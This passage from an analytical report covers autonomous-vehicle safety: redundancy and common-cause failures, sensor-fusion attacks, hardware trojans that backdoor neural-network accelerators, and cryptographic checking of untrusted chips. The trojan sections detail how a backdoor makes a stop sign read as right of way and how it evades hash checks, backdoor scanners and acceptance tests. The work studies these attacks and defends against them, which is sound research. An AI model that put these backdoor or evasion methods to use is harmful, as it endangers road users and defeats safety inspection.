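of trips, or 1 in 100 million. This is why redundancy is so attractive. Two mediocre channels seem to make one excellent system.

But some events disable both channels, such as a power cut, a software bug or a flood. A common-cause failure of this kind changes the sum. If p is the failure probability of each channel and b is the share of failures that have a common cause, the probability of losing both is roughly

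bp + ((1 − b)p)².

With p at 0.0001 and b at 5%, the first term is 0.000005 and the second about 0.000000009. Both channels fail together about 5 times in a million trips, 500 times as often as the simple product gives. Almost all of this comes from the first term, so making each channel ten times as reliable reduces joint failures only tenfold, instead of a hundredfold. It may be cheaper to find and remove shared causes, since halving b roughly halves the total.

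The comparator or voter is in series with the channels. If it fails once in a million trips, and its failure disables the system, adding channels cannot bring the system's failure rate below one in a million.

### Mobileye's "True Redundancy"

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, relies on this multiplication in its case for self-driving cars. Its True Redundancy design has two separate channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and LiDAR. Each builds its own picture of the surroundings, which has to be good enough to drive by, whereas many developers merge the data from all sensors into a single picture. The company argues that it can therefore validate each channel over about 31,600 hours, the square root of a billion, instead of driving a billion hours to validate one combined system. If each channel makes a dangerous error once in 31,600 hours, and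 the errors are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours.

But if 5% of the errors have a common cause, the two channels fail together about once in 630,000 hours. That is still 20 times better than one channel but roughly 1,600 times worse than the target. To bring the time between joint failures close to a billion hours, no more than about one error in 31,600 could have a common cause. Confirming this by counting errors on the road would require about 31,600 errors from one channel. At one error per 31,600 hours, that would take about a billion hours of driving, which the method was supposed to avoid.

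*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Mobileye leaders Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, addresses part of this problem. It allows for imperfect independence by letting joint errors be up to c times as frequent as the product of the separate error rates. With 5% common causes, c would be about 1,600 in the example above, so the argument works only if there are good reasons to think c is much smaller.

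LiDAR and radar provide their own illumination, so darkness and low sun should affect them much less than they affect a camera. Engineers can also test suspected common causes directly, for instance by driving in heavy snow, rather than waiting for them to occur. But an unusual object may cause errors in both channels, and if the channels share a power supply or planning software, a fault in either shared part can defeat both. True Redundancy is a sensible design, but the square-root claim is much stronger than separate tests of each channel can support.

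Two channels also can't reduce missed pedestrians and false alarms at once. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports a pedestrian, it will miss one only when both channels do, but it will brake for every false alarm from either. If it brakes only when both channels report a pedestrian, false alarms become rare but missed pedestrians become more common.

### When an attacker chooses what fails

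These calculations all treat failures as random events. An attacker who can blind a camera and a LiDAR at will can blind both at once, so the probability of both failing by chance no longer matters. Redundancy can still make the attack harder, because the attacker needs more equipment and has to fool several sensors consistently. The added difficulty depends largely on sensor fusion, the way the car combines the sensors' readings.

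In *SoK*, a systematic review of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced sensor attacks through the vehicle, from the first false reading to a crash or an emergency stop. In their analysis, a false reading gets past sensor fusion only if it dominates the combined estimate. Otherwise the other sensors contain it, so an attack that strongly affects one sensor may have no effect on the car. Two specialists independently worked out the chain of errors for each attack and then resolved their differences, so the results are mostly expert judgement, backed by a few experiments.

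A sensor can dominate simply because it is usually the most accurate. A standard fusion method weights each reading by 1 divided by the square of its typical error. Suppose a camera measures distance to within 2 metres and a LiDAR to within 0.1 metres. The weights are 0.25 and 100. If an obstacle is 40 metres away and an attacker makes the LiDAR report 60, the combined estimate is

(0.25 × 40 + 100 × 60) / 100.25 ≈ 59.95 metres.

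The camera was right but had almost no influence. This weighting works best for random errors of the expected size, but it gives an attacker good reason to target the best sensor. The models that combined thermal and colour images in the heat-lamp test presumably had the same weakness.

The median is safer because a single false reading has little effect on it, however extreme the reading is. If three sensors report 40, 41 and 60 metres, the median is 41. To keep a correct majority when k sensors give false readings, a car needs at least 2k + 1 sensors measuring the same thing. A typical car does not have three independent ways to detect a pedestrian at 70 metres.

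With two sensors, the car can at least notice a disagreement. A gap of 20 metres is ten times the camera's typical error, so a simple check would reject it. The check doesn't reveal which sensor is wrong, though, and the attacker can stay below the threshold by moving the false reading gradually, as in the LiDAR experiments with the sliding wall.

Redundant sensors can fail to protect a system if the rule for combining their readings has a gap. In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 dived suddenly over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 passengers. STCE recounts that one of its three air-data units was sending false spikes in the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart got through the flight computers' filter and made the aircraft appear to be stalling, so the computers pushed the nose down. Investigators considered a particle strike extremely unlikely.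 This pattern of spikes was very unlikely to occur by chance, but an attacker who knew how the filter worked could have produced it on purpose.

Software after the fusion step can also strengthen an attack. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a false vehicle injected into a LiDAR scan. It would have to appear very close to the car to cause an emergency stop directly, and injecting an object within 5 metres is difficult with modern sensors. A false vehicle further away is easier to create. If it moves, the tracking software may continue to track it through scans in which the attack fails, and the prediction software may then extend its path into the car's lane, which makes the car brake hard.

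How much protection diverse components provide depends on the attack. A camera and a LiDAR fail differently in the dark, but a film that bends light can mislead both. Two different neural networks provide limited protection, because an image designed to fool one often fools another trained on similar data. Identical processors running in lockstep can expose a fault that an attacker causes in one of them. But if someone altered the design before manufacture, both processors contain the same hidden circuit, so their outputs match and the comparator reports no error.

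## A backdoor built into a neural-network chip

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit made during its design or manufacture. Most trojans have a trigger, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which then does the damage. A trojan in a car's neural-network accelerator can make the car misread a stop sign even though the weights in memory are exactly the ones the developers tested.

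### From bought-in blocks to finished chip

A company that wants a chip for a car camera rarely designs all of it. It buys ready-made design blocks, called IP cores, from specialised suppliers, so the accelerator may come from one firm and the memory controller from another. An integrator combines these blocks with its own circuits. Design software then translates the result into a netlist, which lists every logic gate and its connections, and then into a layout, which gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire. A separate company, the foundry, usually makes the chip from the layout. Most design firms could not afford a modern chip factory, so they have to trust the foundry to build exactly what they sent (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*).

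*Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to insert a trojan into a chip, often requiring only one dishonest participant. A supplier can sell a design block that already contains a trojan, the chip's designer can add one, an outsider can alter the files as they pass between companies, or the foundry can change the circuit before production.

The integrator's options for finding the trojan depend on where it was introduced. If the foundry added it, the integrator still has a trojan-free design to compare the chip with. If it came with a purchased accelerator, the design itself contains the trojan, so comparing the chip with the design would not reveal it.

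Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, were the first to apply hardware Trojans to neural networks. They made a digit classifier give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen image by altering, on average, 0.03% of the neurons in one layer. They assumed that the attacker knew the finished network when the chip went into production, which is realistic if the designer builds the weights permanently into the circuit. But most accelerators run whatever network their owner loads, and that network often doesn't exist yet when the chip is made.

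### The four stages of Evil from Within

Warnecke and colleagues solved this problem with a trojan that the attacker can program later. In the first stage, the attacker adds a small circuit where weights enter the accelerator from memory. The circuit has room for a few replacement weights but holds none yet, so it does nothing.

The second stage begins after the chip is in use. The attacker obtains the network, for example by extracting it from a device, and works out which weights to change so that a chosen pattern in the image produces a chosen wrong label. In the third stage, the attacker loads the new weights into the trojan, perhaps during a workshop visit or through an over-the-air update. A manufacturer's entire fleet could contain the dormant circuit, even if the attacker loads the harmful weights into only a few selected cars.

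In the fourth stage, the car drives as usual. Its software sends the original weights to the accelerator, and the trojan detects the ones it targets and replaces them with its own before the calculation starts. The network still labels ordinary signs correctly, but it mislabels a stop sign that carries the trigger.

An accelerator has little memory to spare, so the attacker needs a backdoor that changes very few weights. The researchers searched for one by training the network to give the right label without the trigger and the wrong label with it, while penalising every departure from the original weights. If the penalty counts only how many weights change, training produces two or three very large changes. These cause a problem in quantisation, because the scale depends on the largest and smallest weights. If the weights run from −0.5 to 0.5 and 255 steps cover that range, a weight of 0.2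 is 51 steps from zero. If the backdoor raises one weight to 3, the same 255 steps have to cover a range of 3.5, and 0.2 is only about 15 steps from zero. Nearly every stored number changes, so the trojan would have to replace nearly all of them.

In the traffic-sign network, a backdoor of this type needed 2 changes before quantisation and 43,739 afterwards. With a penalty on the total size of the changes, it needed 7 changes both before and after quantisation.

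### Stop signs read as right of way

The researchers built the trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, now part of AMD, and ran it on a ZCU104 development board. The board contains an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture. The network was VGG-16, an image classifier, trained on photographs of German traffic signs. For the attack, the researchers used 30 photographs of stop signs they had taken in their own city, not the network's training data.

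The trigger was a 50-by-50-pixel square covering 6.25% of a 200-by-200-pixel image. With 30 replaced weights, the accelerator classified 78.15% of stop signs with the trigger as right-of-way signs, which tell drivers that they have priority. With further changes, the success rate levelled off at about 83%. The network's accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at around 94%, about the same as without the backdoor. The trojan made the accelerator's circuit 0.24% larger and added no clock cycles to the running time.

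Warnecke and colleagues say the 30 weights make up 0.069% of the network's parameters, but that percentage fits only the last layer, which has about 44,000 weights. The whole network has more than ten million, so the 30 weights are a much smaller share of it.

The 78.15% success rate is harder to apply to a real road because the researchers measured it on test images, without a car. A car approaching a sign takes many pictures of it, and the commercial cars in the sticker tests kept a sign in memory once they had detected it. If a car took five pictures and the errors were independent, it would misclassify all five only about 29% of the time (0.7815⁵). Pictures of the same sign are similar, so the real figure is probably higher.

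### Why the checks on the model find nothing

A hash check doesn't detect this trojan because the weights in memory are the original ones. The trojan swaps them after the check, inside the accelerator. In the notation of the three premises, M(w) = w still holds, but the chip computes f_w′ instead of f_w. Secure boot doesn't detect the trojan either, because all the software is genuine.

Other defences look for backdoors in the network itself. Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner, searches for a small pattern that pushes any image towards the same label. The file it examines contains no such pattern, because the backdoor exists only while the accelerator is running.

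A monitor that watches the values inside the network as it runs might detect the trojan, though Warnecke and colleagues expect it to slow the accelerator considerably. The monitor might also be untrustworthy, because the monitoring counters proposed against bit flips are part of the accelerator, and a dishonest supplier would design them too. The researchers suggest shuffling the order in which weights go to the chip, which would prevent the trojan from finding the ones it should replace but would not reveal that the trojan exists.

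### HAMLOCK splits the backdoor in two

The Xilinx trojan has to store weights and detect when to insert them. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler circuit by moving part of the attack into the model. They changed a few weights so that one to three neurons output an unusually high value when the trigger is in the image. Without the altered chip, the model still labels the image correctly. On the altered chip, one small circuit detects the high values, and another raises the score of the attacker's chosen label.

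The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel square. The table shows how often it produced the attacker's label. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, GTSRB is the German traffic-sign collection, and LeNet is a small digit classifier.

| Images | Network | Model alone | Altered chip, one neuron | Altered chip, three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 0.0% | 100% | 96.8% |
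| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 0.2% | 100% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.5% | 100% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 0.1% | 100% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.1% | 100% | 97.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 3 percentage points. Neural Cleanse and a second scanner never flagged the model, even though scanners usually find this kind of trigger easily. Tests for picking out images with a trigger did no better than guessing. But the researchers added the square to digital images, and on a real sign, a patch only three pixels wide would have to activate the backdoor despite blur, noise and changes in distance.

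Unlike Evil from Within, HAMLOCK changes the stored weights, so anyone with a hash of the original model could detect it by comparing hashes. Amgain and colleagues describe two situations in which this check doesn't help. The victim may download a model that the attacker altered before publishing it, or may send a clean model to a hardware company that alters it while preparing it for the chip. In the second case, they consider it practically impossible for the victim to read the weights from the finished device.

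The claim that the trojan is undetectable in hardware rests on weaker evidence. Amgain and colleagues report a power overhead "as low as 0.01%", but the overhead depends mostly on the size of the accelerator. The three-neuron circuit always uses about 0.024 milliwatts, which adds 0.01% to the power of their ResNet-18 accelerator (187 milliwatts) and 3.39% to that of their very compact VGG-16 accelerator (0.7 milliwatts). These figures come from a circuit design for an older manufacturing process, and nobody made the chip.

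The researchers also did not try to find the trojan with hardware tests. They argue that testing the chip with many inputs would almost never trigger it, and that normal variation between chips would hide the extra power use. The first argument is convincing, because there are far more possible images than anyone could test. The second is plausible for an overhead of 0.01%, but at 3.39% it needs to be checked by measurement.

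### FINN-Tro and the test that resets the clock

Software tools can also insert a trojan. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) attacked FINN, an open-source program that turns a quantised network into a circuit for an FPGA. They assumed that the attacker controls part of this program, for instance as a dishonest employee, but has neither the model nor its training data. Their altered version adds a counter to the circuit for the network's last layer. After a set number of images, the trojan changes the scores, either once per cycle or permanently.

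On a PYNQ-Z1 board, the most destructive version added a large number to the score of one class from the fifth image onwards. Accuracy fell from 92.96% to 10.12% on handwritten digits and from 84.19% to 10.00% on CIFAR-10, as expected from a network that always gives the same answer, since about one image in ten belongs to that class. The mildest version reduced accuracy by only 0.90 percentage points. Speed hardly changed and power use stayed within 9 milliwatts of the original, although the chip design used up to 7.49% more of some types of circuit element.

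FINN checks the circuit it generates by simulating it and comparing the output with a reference. But it tests a single image and resets the circuit for each check, so the counter never reaches five. Testing a handful of images in a row would have caught this trojan, but the attacker can choose a higher number. At 30 images per second, a 32-bit counter takes about four and a half years of operation to run out, provided that it keeps its count when the power is off, and no acceptance test lasts that long.

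Passing a test therefore shows only that the chip worked under the test's conditions. This is usually enough to find design mistakes, because they aren't designed to stay hidden during testing, as a backdoor can be. Ahmed and colleagues call for stronger checks on the generated circuit itself.

### What the attacker needs

The three attacks make different demands on the attacker.

| Attack | Attacker controls | Attacker needs the model | Attacker needs the device later | Tested on |
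|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | Accelerator design or manufacture | Yes, after the chip is in use | Yes | FPGA board |
| Amgain and colleagues | Both the model and the chip | Yes, before it goes onto the chip | No | Circuit design |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Design software | No | No | FPGA board |

Access to the design is the most plausible of these assumptions, because so many companies handle the design. Warnecke and colleagues acknowledge that their attack takes considerable resources, but consider it within reach of states and multinational corporations. HAMLOCK has a narrower range of targets. It applies to small devices with custom-made accelerators and excludes ordinary processors and GPUs.

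The weakest part of Evil from Within is its assumption that the attacker can later load data into the car's accelerator. Someone with that access can probably alter the car's software too, and would not need a trojan to cause a crash. The trojan is mainly useful to an attacker who wants the car to pass every inspection afterwards. The experiment also skipped a difficult step, because the researchers loaded the replacement weights by reprogramming the FPGA, which any FPGA allows. A chip with fixed circuits would need a hidden way to load them, which the 0.24% figure does not include.

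Software updates are a bigger problem for the attacker than needing to know the model, since every car of the same type normally runs the same network. Warnecke and colleagues' trojan activates only for the original model, so it would need a looser rule for recognising its target after an update. The backdoor changes themselves still worked most of the time when they retrained their networks slightly, as a manufacturer might for an update.

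A trojan that does nothing most of the time is the easiest to hide, but whether any of the three escapes detection also depends on how the buyer chooses to inspect the chip.

### Looking for a trojan

The traditional way to detect a trojan is to compare the suspect chip with a "golden" one known to be free of trojans. This suits changes made at the foundry, but a buyer of a trojan-infected design block has no golden chip, because every chip made from the block contains the trojan.

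Chips can be compared by measuring a side channel, such as power use, since extra circuitry draws extra current. Measurement noise and small differences between chips can hide a small trojan, especially one that is inactive during the test. *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* (2026) cites a method by Baltagi, Nasser and Baghdadi, also from 2026, that applies machine learning to power measurements to look for trojans in AI accelerators. The HAMLOCK experiments do not include a test of this kind.

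Another way is to take the chip apart and photograph it with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so the buyer can inspect only a sample. A change in the foundry's master patterns affects every chip made from them, so inspecting one chip may be enough to find it. But if only 1% of the delivered chips contain the trojan, a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including one of them (1 − 0.99²⁰). The images also have to be very sharp. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that high-quality images of the layer where wires meet transistors cost 16 times as much as images of a wiring layer.

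Dorschel and colleagues tested how much such images can reveal, using a public collection of photographs of four chips with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. An earlier team had swapped some of the chips' standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip. Their new method compares the pattern of vertical connections in each cell with the average pattern for its type, and it found every swap in all four chips.

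The same study also found pairs of cells that do different things but look the same in the photographs. Most are logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. The researchers designed a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor, by swapping cells for their lookalikes. The backdoor gives ordinary software privileges it should not have, and the photographs would not reveal it. Imaging that shows the chemical treatment of the silicon might, but covering a whole chip this way would be expensive. Preventing the problem is cheaper, because a designer can identify the confusable pairs in advance and avoid using them, with little effect on chip area or speed.

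A buyer who has the netlist can look for trojans before the chip goes into production. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, trained a program to recognize which connections between gates are typical of a design and to rank gates by how unusual their surroundings are. It doesn't need a trojan-free reference design for comparison. On average, the 10% of gates ranked most suspicious included 60% of the trojan gates, and in the largest design, with 9.87 million elements, they included 90%.

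Even so, 10% of that design is nearly a million elements, of which about 154 belonged to the trojan. An engineer might need to find only a few of these to recognise the trojan, but would still have to work through a very long list of false alarms. Real chips would produce more false alarms, because they contain unusual test circuitry, which the public benchmark circuits lacked. The designs were mostly processors and encryption circuits, not AI accelerators. Attackers can use similar tools too. *TrojanGYM* (2026), part of a growing line of work on automated insertion, uses a language model to write trojans and a detector to improve them.

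An open design would let outsiders search for backdoors too. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents examine one block of NVDLA, an accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published. The block receives configuration commands, and in simulation it accepted all 31 test commands without checking whether the sender had permission. This is a missing safeguard, not a trojan, and it is harmless if another part of the chip does the checking. The agents found it because they had chosen to test for permissions, but a trojan may do something that nobody thinks to test. The foundry could also build something other than the published design.

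Buyers can also check the chip's answers against a trusted calculation. This catches a trojan only if the trojan acts during the check.

### The search for a real case

There appears to be no publicly confirmed trojan in a deployed AI chip. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that incidents with AI accelerators have not been widely observed. The summary of Osborne's overview, *AI's hidden attack surface* (2026), lists memory exploits, firmware bypasses and counterfeit chips as the reasons for concern about AI hardware. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that trojans are rare, because few buyers take their chips apart and a good trojan would leave no trace in ordinary use.

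The best-known claim of a backdoor in a conventional chip comes from Skorobogatov and Woods (2012). *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* reported one in the ProASIC3, an FPGA made by Actel (by then owned by Microsemi). The chip's test interface had undocumented functions protected by a secret key. Someone with the key and physical access could switch off the chip's security and read or change the design stored on it. The researchers extracted the key in one day and, according to their reply on Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012), found the same key in every chip of four product families.

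An early draft became public by accident, and news reports turned it into a story about Chinese manufacturers sabotaging American weapons. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov rejects this story and points out that the papers never blamed China. The same page includes an earlier letter to government officials that mentions fears of Chinese cyberattacks and describes the chip as made in China, but attributes the backdoor to the manufacturer.

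Microsemi denied building in a backdoor. Evertiq reported that the company also said it had been unable to confirm or deny the researchers' findings. According to SecurityWeek, Microsemi checks that the feature is disabled in the devices it ships, so it was unclear whether the researchers had tested a new chip or a used one. The company added that customers could choose a security setting that blocks all such access. Skorobogatov later wrote that Microsemi had reviewed the findings and confirmed that the feature was the factory's test interface.

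If so, the two sides agree on most of the facts and disagree about whether to call it a backdoor. Manufacturers need a way to test chips, and there is no public evidence that anyone added this test interface to do harm, so it does not meet the definition of a hardware trojan. Amgain and colleagues go too far when they cite it as a documented silicon backdoor without mentioning the dispute. But a secret key that unlocks every chip in four product families is dangerous whatever its purpose, and Skorobogatov and Woods point out that no software update can remove it. On a chip with fixed circuits, a trojan like the one in Evil from Within also needs a hidden way in, which a test interface of this kind would provide.

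## Checking the results of an untrusted chip

An accelerator has to be fast, so it is usually a complicated chip that many companies helped to make. A slower, simpler processor that the designer has reason to trust may still be able to check its results, because checking a result is often much easier than computing it. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes many trial divisions, but a single multiplication confirms that they are 89 and 97. Most of a neural network's work is multiplying matrices, and checking a matrix product also takes less work than computing it. Such checking is probably the best argument against treating untrustworthy hardware as a hard limit on security.

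### Freivalds' test

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two matrices, one combines each row of the first with each column of the second. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]].

Suppose an untrusted chip multiplies A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The bottom-right entry should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, and the other three entries are correct. Redoing the multiplication would reveal the error, but then there would be no point in using the chip.

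In 1977, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a cheaper test. The checker picks a random vector s, multiplies B by s and then A by the result, and compares this with C times s. With s = (1, 1):

- B × s = (11, 15), and A × (11, 15) = (41, 93);
- C × s = (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94).

The results differ, so the chip's answer is wrong. With s = (1, 0), the test misses the error. Both calculations give (19, 43) because the zero cancels the column that contains the error.

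If each entry of s is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the test misses this error half the time. Twenty tests with fresh vectors all miss it only about once in a million attempts. A single test does about as well if the checker chooses each entry from a million values, because only a zero in the second position then hides the error. Several errors in a row are no easier to hide, because once the random numbers multiplying the other errors are fixed, at most one value of the last makes the errors cancel. A correct answer therefore always passes, and any wrong answer has at most a one in a million chance of passing, provided that the chip doesn't know s in advance.

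Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while the test takes three million.

### Checking one image at a time

A camera in a car usually delivers one image at a time, so in many layers the accelerator multiplies a large weight matrix W by a single vector x to get y = Wx. To test y with a random vector r, the checker needs the product rW. As Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maverick*, calculating rW takes as much work as calculating y. The checker could wait for a batch of images and test them together, but at 30 images per second, a batch of 256 takes 8.5 seconds to fill.

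Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, solved this problem by using the fact that the weights stay the same from one image to the next. The trusted processor picks r and calculates rW once, in advance, and keeps both secret. For each image it then only has to check that

(rW) · x = r · y.

Suppose W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and r = (2, 3), so rW = (11, 16). For x = (5, 7), the correct answer is y = Wx = (19, 43). Then (rW)x is 11 × 5 + 16 × 7 = 167, and ry is 2 × 19 + 3 × 43 = 167. If the chip returns 44 instead of 43, ry becomes 170, which doesn't match (rW)x, so the check detects the error.

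The check works only if r is kept secret from the chip. A chip with access to r could add 3 to the first number and subtract 2 from the second, and the false answer (22, 41) would also give 167. Each false answer that fails the check also rules out one guess about r, so the trusted processor should pick a new r after a failure.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the check takes 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. The saving is similar in convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture and account for most of the computation in image networks. A layer with 256 filters of 3 by 3 multiplies each input by about 2,304 weights, while the check uses each input and output only once.

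The trusted processor calculates rW from the original weights, so the check would almost certainly catch a trojan that swaps weights inside the accelerator. It would also catch a bit flip in the accelerator's copy of the weights if the flip changed the result. The check can therefore replace two of the three premises about hardware, those about memory and the chip. Unlike a comparison of two identical processors, it still works if every accelerator contains the same trojan.

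### What SafetyNets and Slalom cost

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017), the first system to check neural networks in this way, was designed to let a weak computer verify results from an untrusted cloud server. It uses a series of random questions, called the sum-check protocol, instead of a secret vector.

Suppose the server claims that the values of g(a, b) = a + 2b + 3ab add up to 9 when a and b can each be 0 or 1. The client asks for the sum over b alone, as a formula in a. The correct answer is h(a) = 5a + 2, and the client confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 2 + 7 = 9. It then picks a random a, say 4, and the server has to justify h(4) = 22 in the same way. At the end, the client calculates the value of g at one random point. A server that claimed a total of 10 would have to send a false formula to pass the first check. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula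 almost always gives the wrong value at a random a, and the server then has another false claim to defend. With 20 variables, the client needs 20 short rounds instead of adding up a million values.

For a four-layer speech network, checking was 8 to 82 times faster than running the network on the same laptop processor, and the speedup was greatest for the largest batches. The server took only 5% longer, and the two sides exchanged less than 8 kilobytes. But in this test SafetyNets worked on batches of at least 256 inputs, and the network had to square numbers between layers instead of using the usual functions.

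Tramèr and Boneh removed both restrictions. Their trusted part was an enclave, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program even from the operating system. The enclave sent the matrix multiplications to an untrusted GPU in the same computer, checked the results and did everything else itself. It tested each layer twice using random numbers, each with about a million possible values. The chance that a wrong result from the GPU would pass the checks in a 50-layer network was less than 1 in 22 billion.

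Compared with running the whole network in the enclave, this was up to 20.3 times faster for VGG-16. For MobileNet, which is designed for small devices, it was only 3.6 times faster, because MobileNet does fewer multiplications per number and so there is less work to save. The enclave alone processed 16 MobileNet images per second, so the combination handled roughly 58. That is fast enough for video, but about a fifteenth of the 900 images per second that the GPU processed alone and unchecked. The GPU accounted for at most a tenth of the running time, and the enclave's work took up most of the rest.

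Neither team used embedded hardware. Slalom ran on a desktop computer, where the enclave and the GPU exchanged more than 50 megabytes per VGG-16 image. At 30 images per second, they would exchange more than 1.5 gigabytes per second, a considerable load for a small device.

### Proofs of inference in 2025 and 2026

A cryptographic proof of inference is a file showing that a particular network produced a particular answer from a particular input. The untrusted chip can produce the proof itself, because a false proof would almost certainly fail the check. Anyone can check the proof at any later time without the weights (Solberg, *Sable*, 2026). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents proofs as a way for customers to confirm which model answered them.

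Researchers can now prove the results of much larger networks than the four-layer ones of 2017. By 2024, a system called zkLLM could produce a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *ZKTorch* (2025) proved every model in the edge section of MLPerf, a standard set of speed tests, though it did so on a server. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves answers from a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4. The table compares recent systems. Its figure for zkPyTorch comes from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), and its figures for FlashProve come from Merbaum and colleagues.

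| System | What it verifies | Time to make the proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPyTorch | One image, VGG-16 | 2.2 s | Not given |
| Sable | 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s on one GPU | 18.8 s on one processor core |
| FlashProve | One token after a 1,024-token prompt, Llama 4 | 58.8 s on one GPU | About 21 s |
| Maverick | One token, Qwen3-32B | No proof needed | 8.5 ms on a laptop |

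Making a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined sold proofs of inference, and rated the technique as still needing research.

A car could not produce such proofs while driving. At 60 km/h, it would travel 37 metres in the 2.2 seconds needed to prove the result for one image. Sable's smallest test on Qwen2.5-32B also needed about 100 gigabytes of main memory, plus 37 on the GPU. Checking the proof is easier, but it still takes 19 seconds on a server's processor core, which is far too slow for braking, and the proof takes up 135 megabytes. *NanoZK* (2026) splits a language model into parts and produces a much smaller proof for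 each, about 3.6 kilobytes, but one common type of part takes 6.3 seconds to prove.

An embedded device also has little need for a proof that works at a distance, because its checker can sit next to the accelerator and prepare its secret from the weights. Maverick is closer to what a car could use. It builds on Freivalds' test but first encodes the results so that any error spreads over many entries and checking a few at random will probably find it. The server streams the results of all matrix products to the user's computer, which checks them and carries out the steps in between. A laptop with no separate graphics card could use the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 this way at 7 to 15 tokens per second, storing 3.3 gigabytes of data instead of 400.

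These savings depend on the size of the matrices. In a test by Merbaum and colleagues, a server processor took 135 milliseconds to multiply a matrix 16,384 numbers wide by a vector and 4 milliseconds to check the result. At a width of 256, the multiplication took 0.02 milliseconds and the check took 0.08. For a very small network, such as one that listens for a single word, the trusted processor might as well do all the work.

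### What can still go wrong

The equation in Freivalds' test is only guaranteed to hold if the arithmetic is exact. Floating-point rounding could make a correctly working chip fail the test, and tolerating rounding errors would let an attacker introduce small errors. Quantised accelerators avoid this problem, but one that rounds its sums before returning them would also have to provide the unrounded sums. Converting a network to integers can also make it less accurate. Slalom's image classifiers lost at most half a percentage point of accuracy, while Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time.

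The checker also needs the true weights. If an attacker alters them before the trusted processor calculates rW, the accelerator's results will match the altered weights and pass every test. The device therefore still has to check the weights against a stored hash.

The checks must also cover the steps between matrix products, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Otherwise, a chip could do every multiplication correctly but pass the wrong numbers from one layer to the next. In Slalom, the enclave carried out these steps, which is practical because they make up only about 1.5% of the computation in VGG-16. The software that turns the network's scores into a braking command also needs checking, because the matrix tests do not cover it.

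A failed check shows that the answer is wrong but doesn't provide the right one. The trusted processor could run the network itself, but if the accelerator takes 30 milliseconds and the trusted processor is 100 times slower, the answer arrives after 3 seconds, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 50 metres. Lee and colleagues warn that in autonomous driving, failing to get a decision in time can itself cause harm. A malicious chip could cause such a delay by failing every check. The car would need a backup that doesn't use the accelerator, such as a simpler network on the trusted processor or emergency braking based on radar.

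Checking a chip's results does not catch a false sensor reading. If a heat lamp makes a pedestrian fade from a thermal image, a trustworthy accelerator will process the image correctly, and the resulting output of "no pedestrian" will pass the check. Ghodsi and colleagues similarly note that their system cannot catch the network's own mistakes, because the server ran the network correctly.

### How small the trusted part can be

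These checks remove the need to trust the accelerator to compute correctly, but the designer must still trust the checker, its source of random numbers and the memory that holds its secrets. An attacker who reads r can forge answers, so the checker needs the same kind of protection as a device's cryptographic keys. Slalom relied on Intel's enclaves, and by the time it was published, researchers had found several ways to extract information from them. Tramèr and Boneh expected Intel to fix these weaknesses and suggested a separate security chip as an alternative.

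The car's main processor would be a convenient checker, but it may not be a good one. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker who fully controls the processor that sends work to an accelerator may not need to attack the accelerator at all. A separate checker could be much simpler and therefore easier to inspect, and an older factory that the buyer trusts could make it. Wahby and colleagues proposed this arrangement for general computations in 2016. According to Tramèr and Boneh, the proofs in that scheme required so much computation that they were worthwhile only if the untrusted chip was more than two decades ahead of the trusted one. Freivalds' test requires little enough computation to be worthwhile with a far smaller gap.

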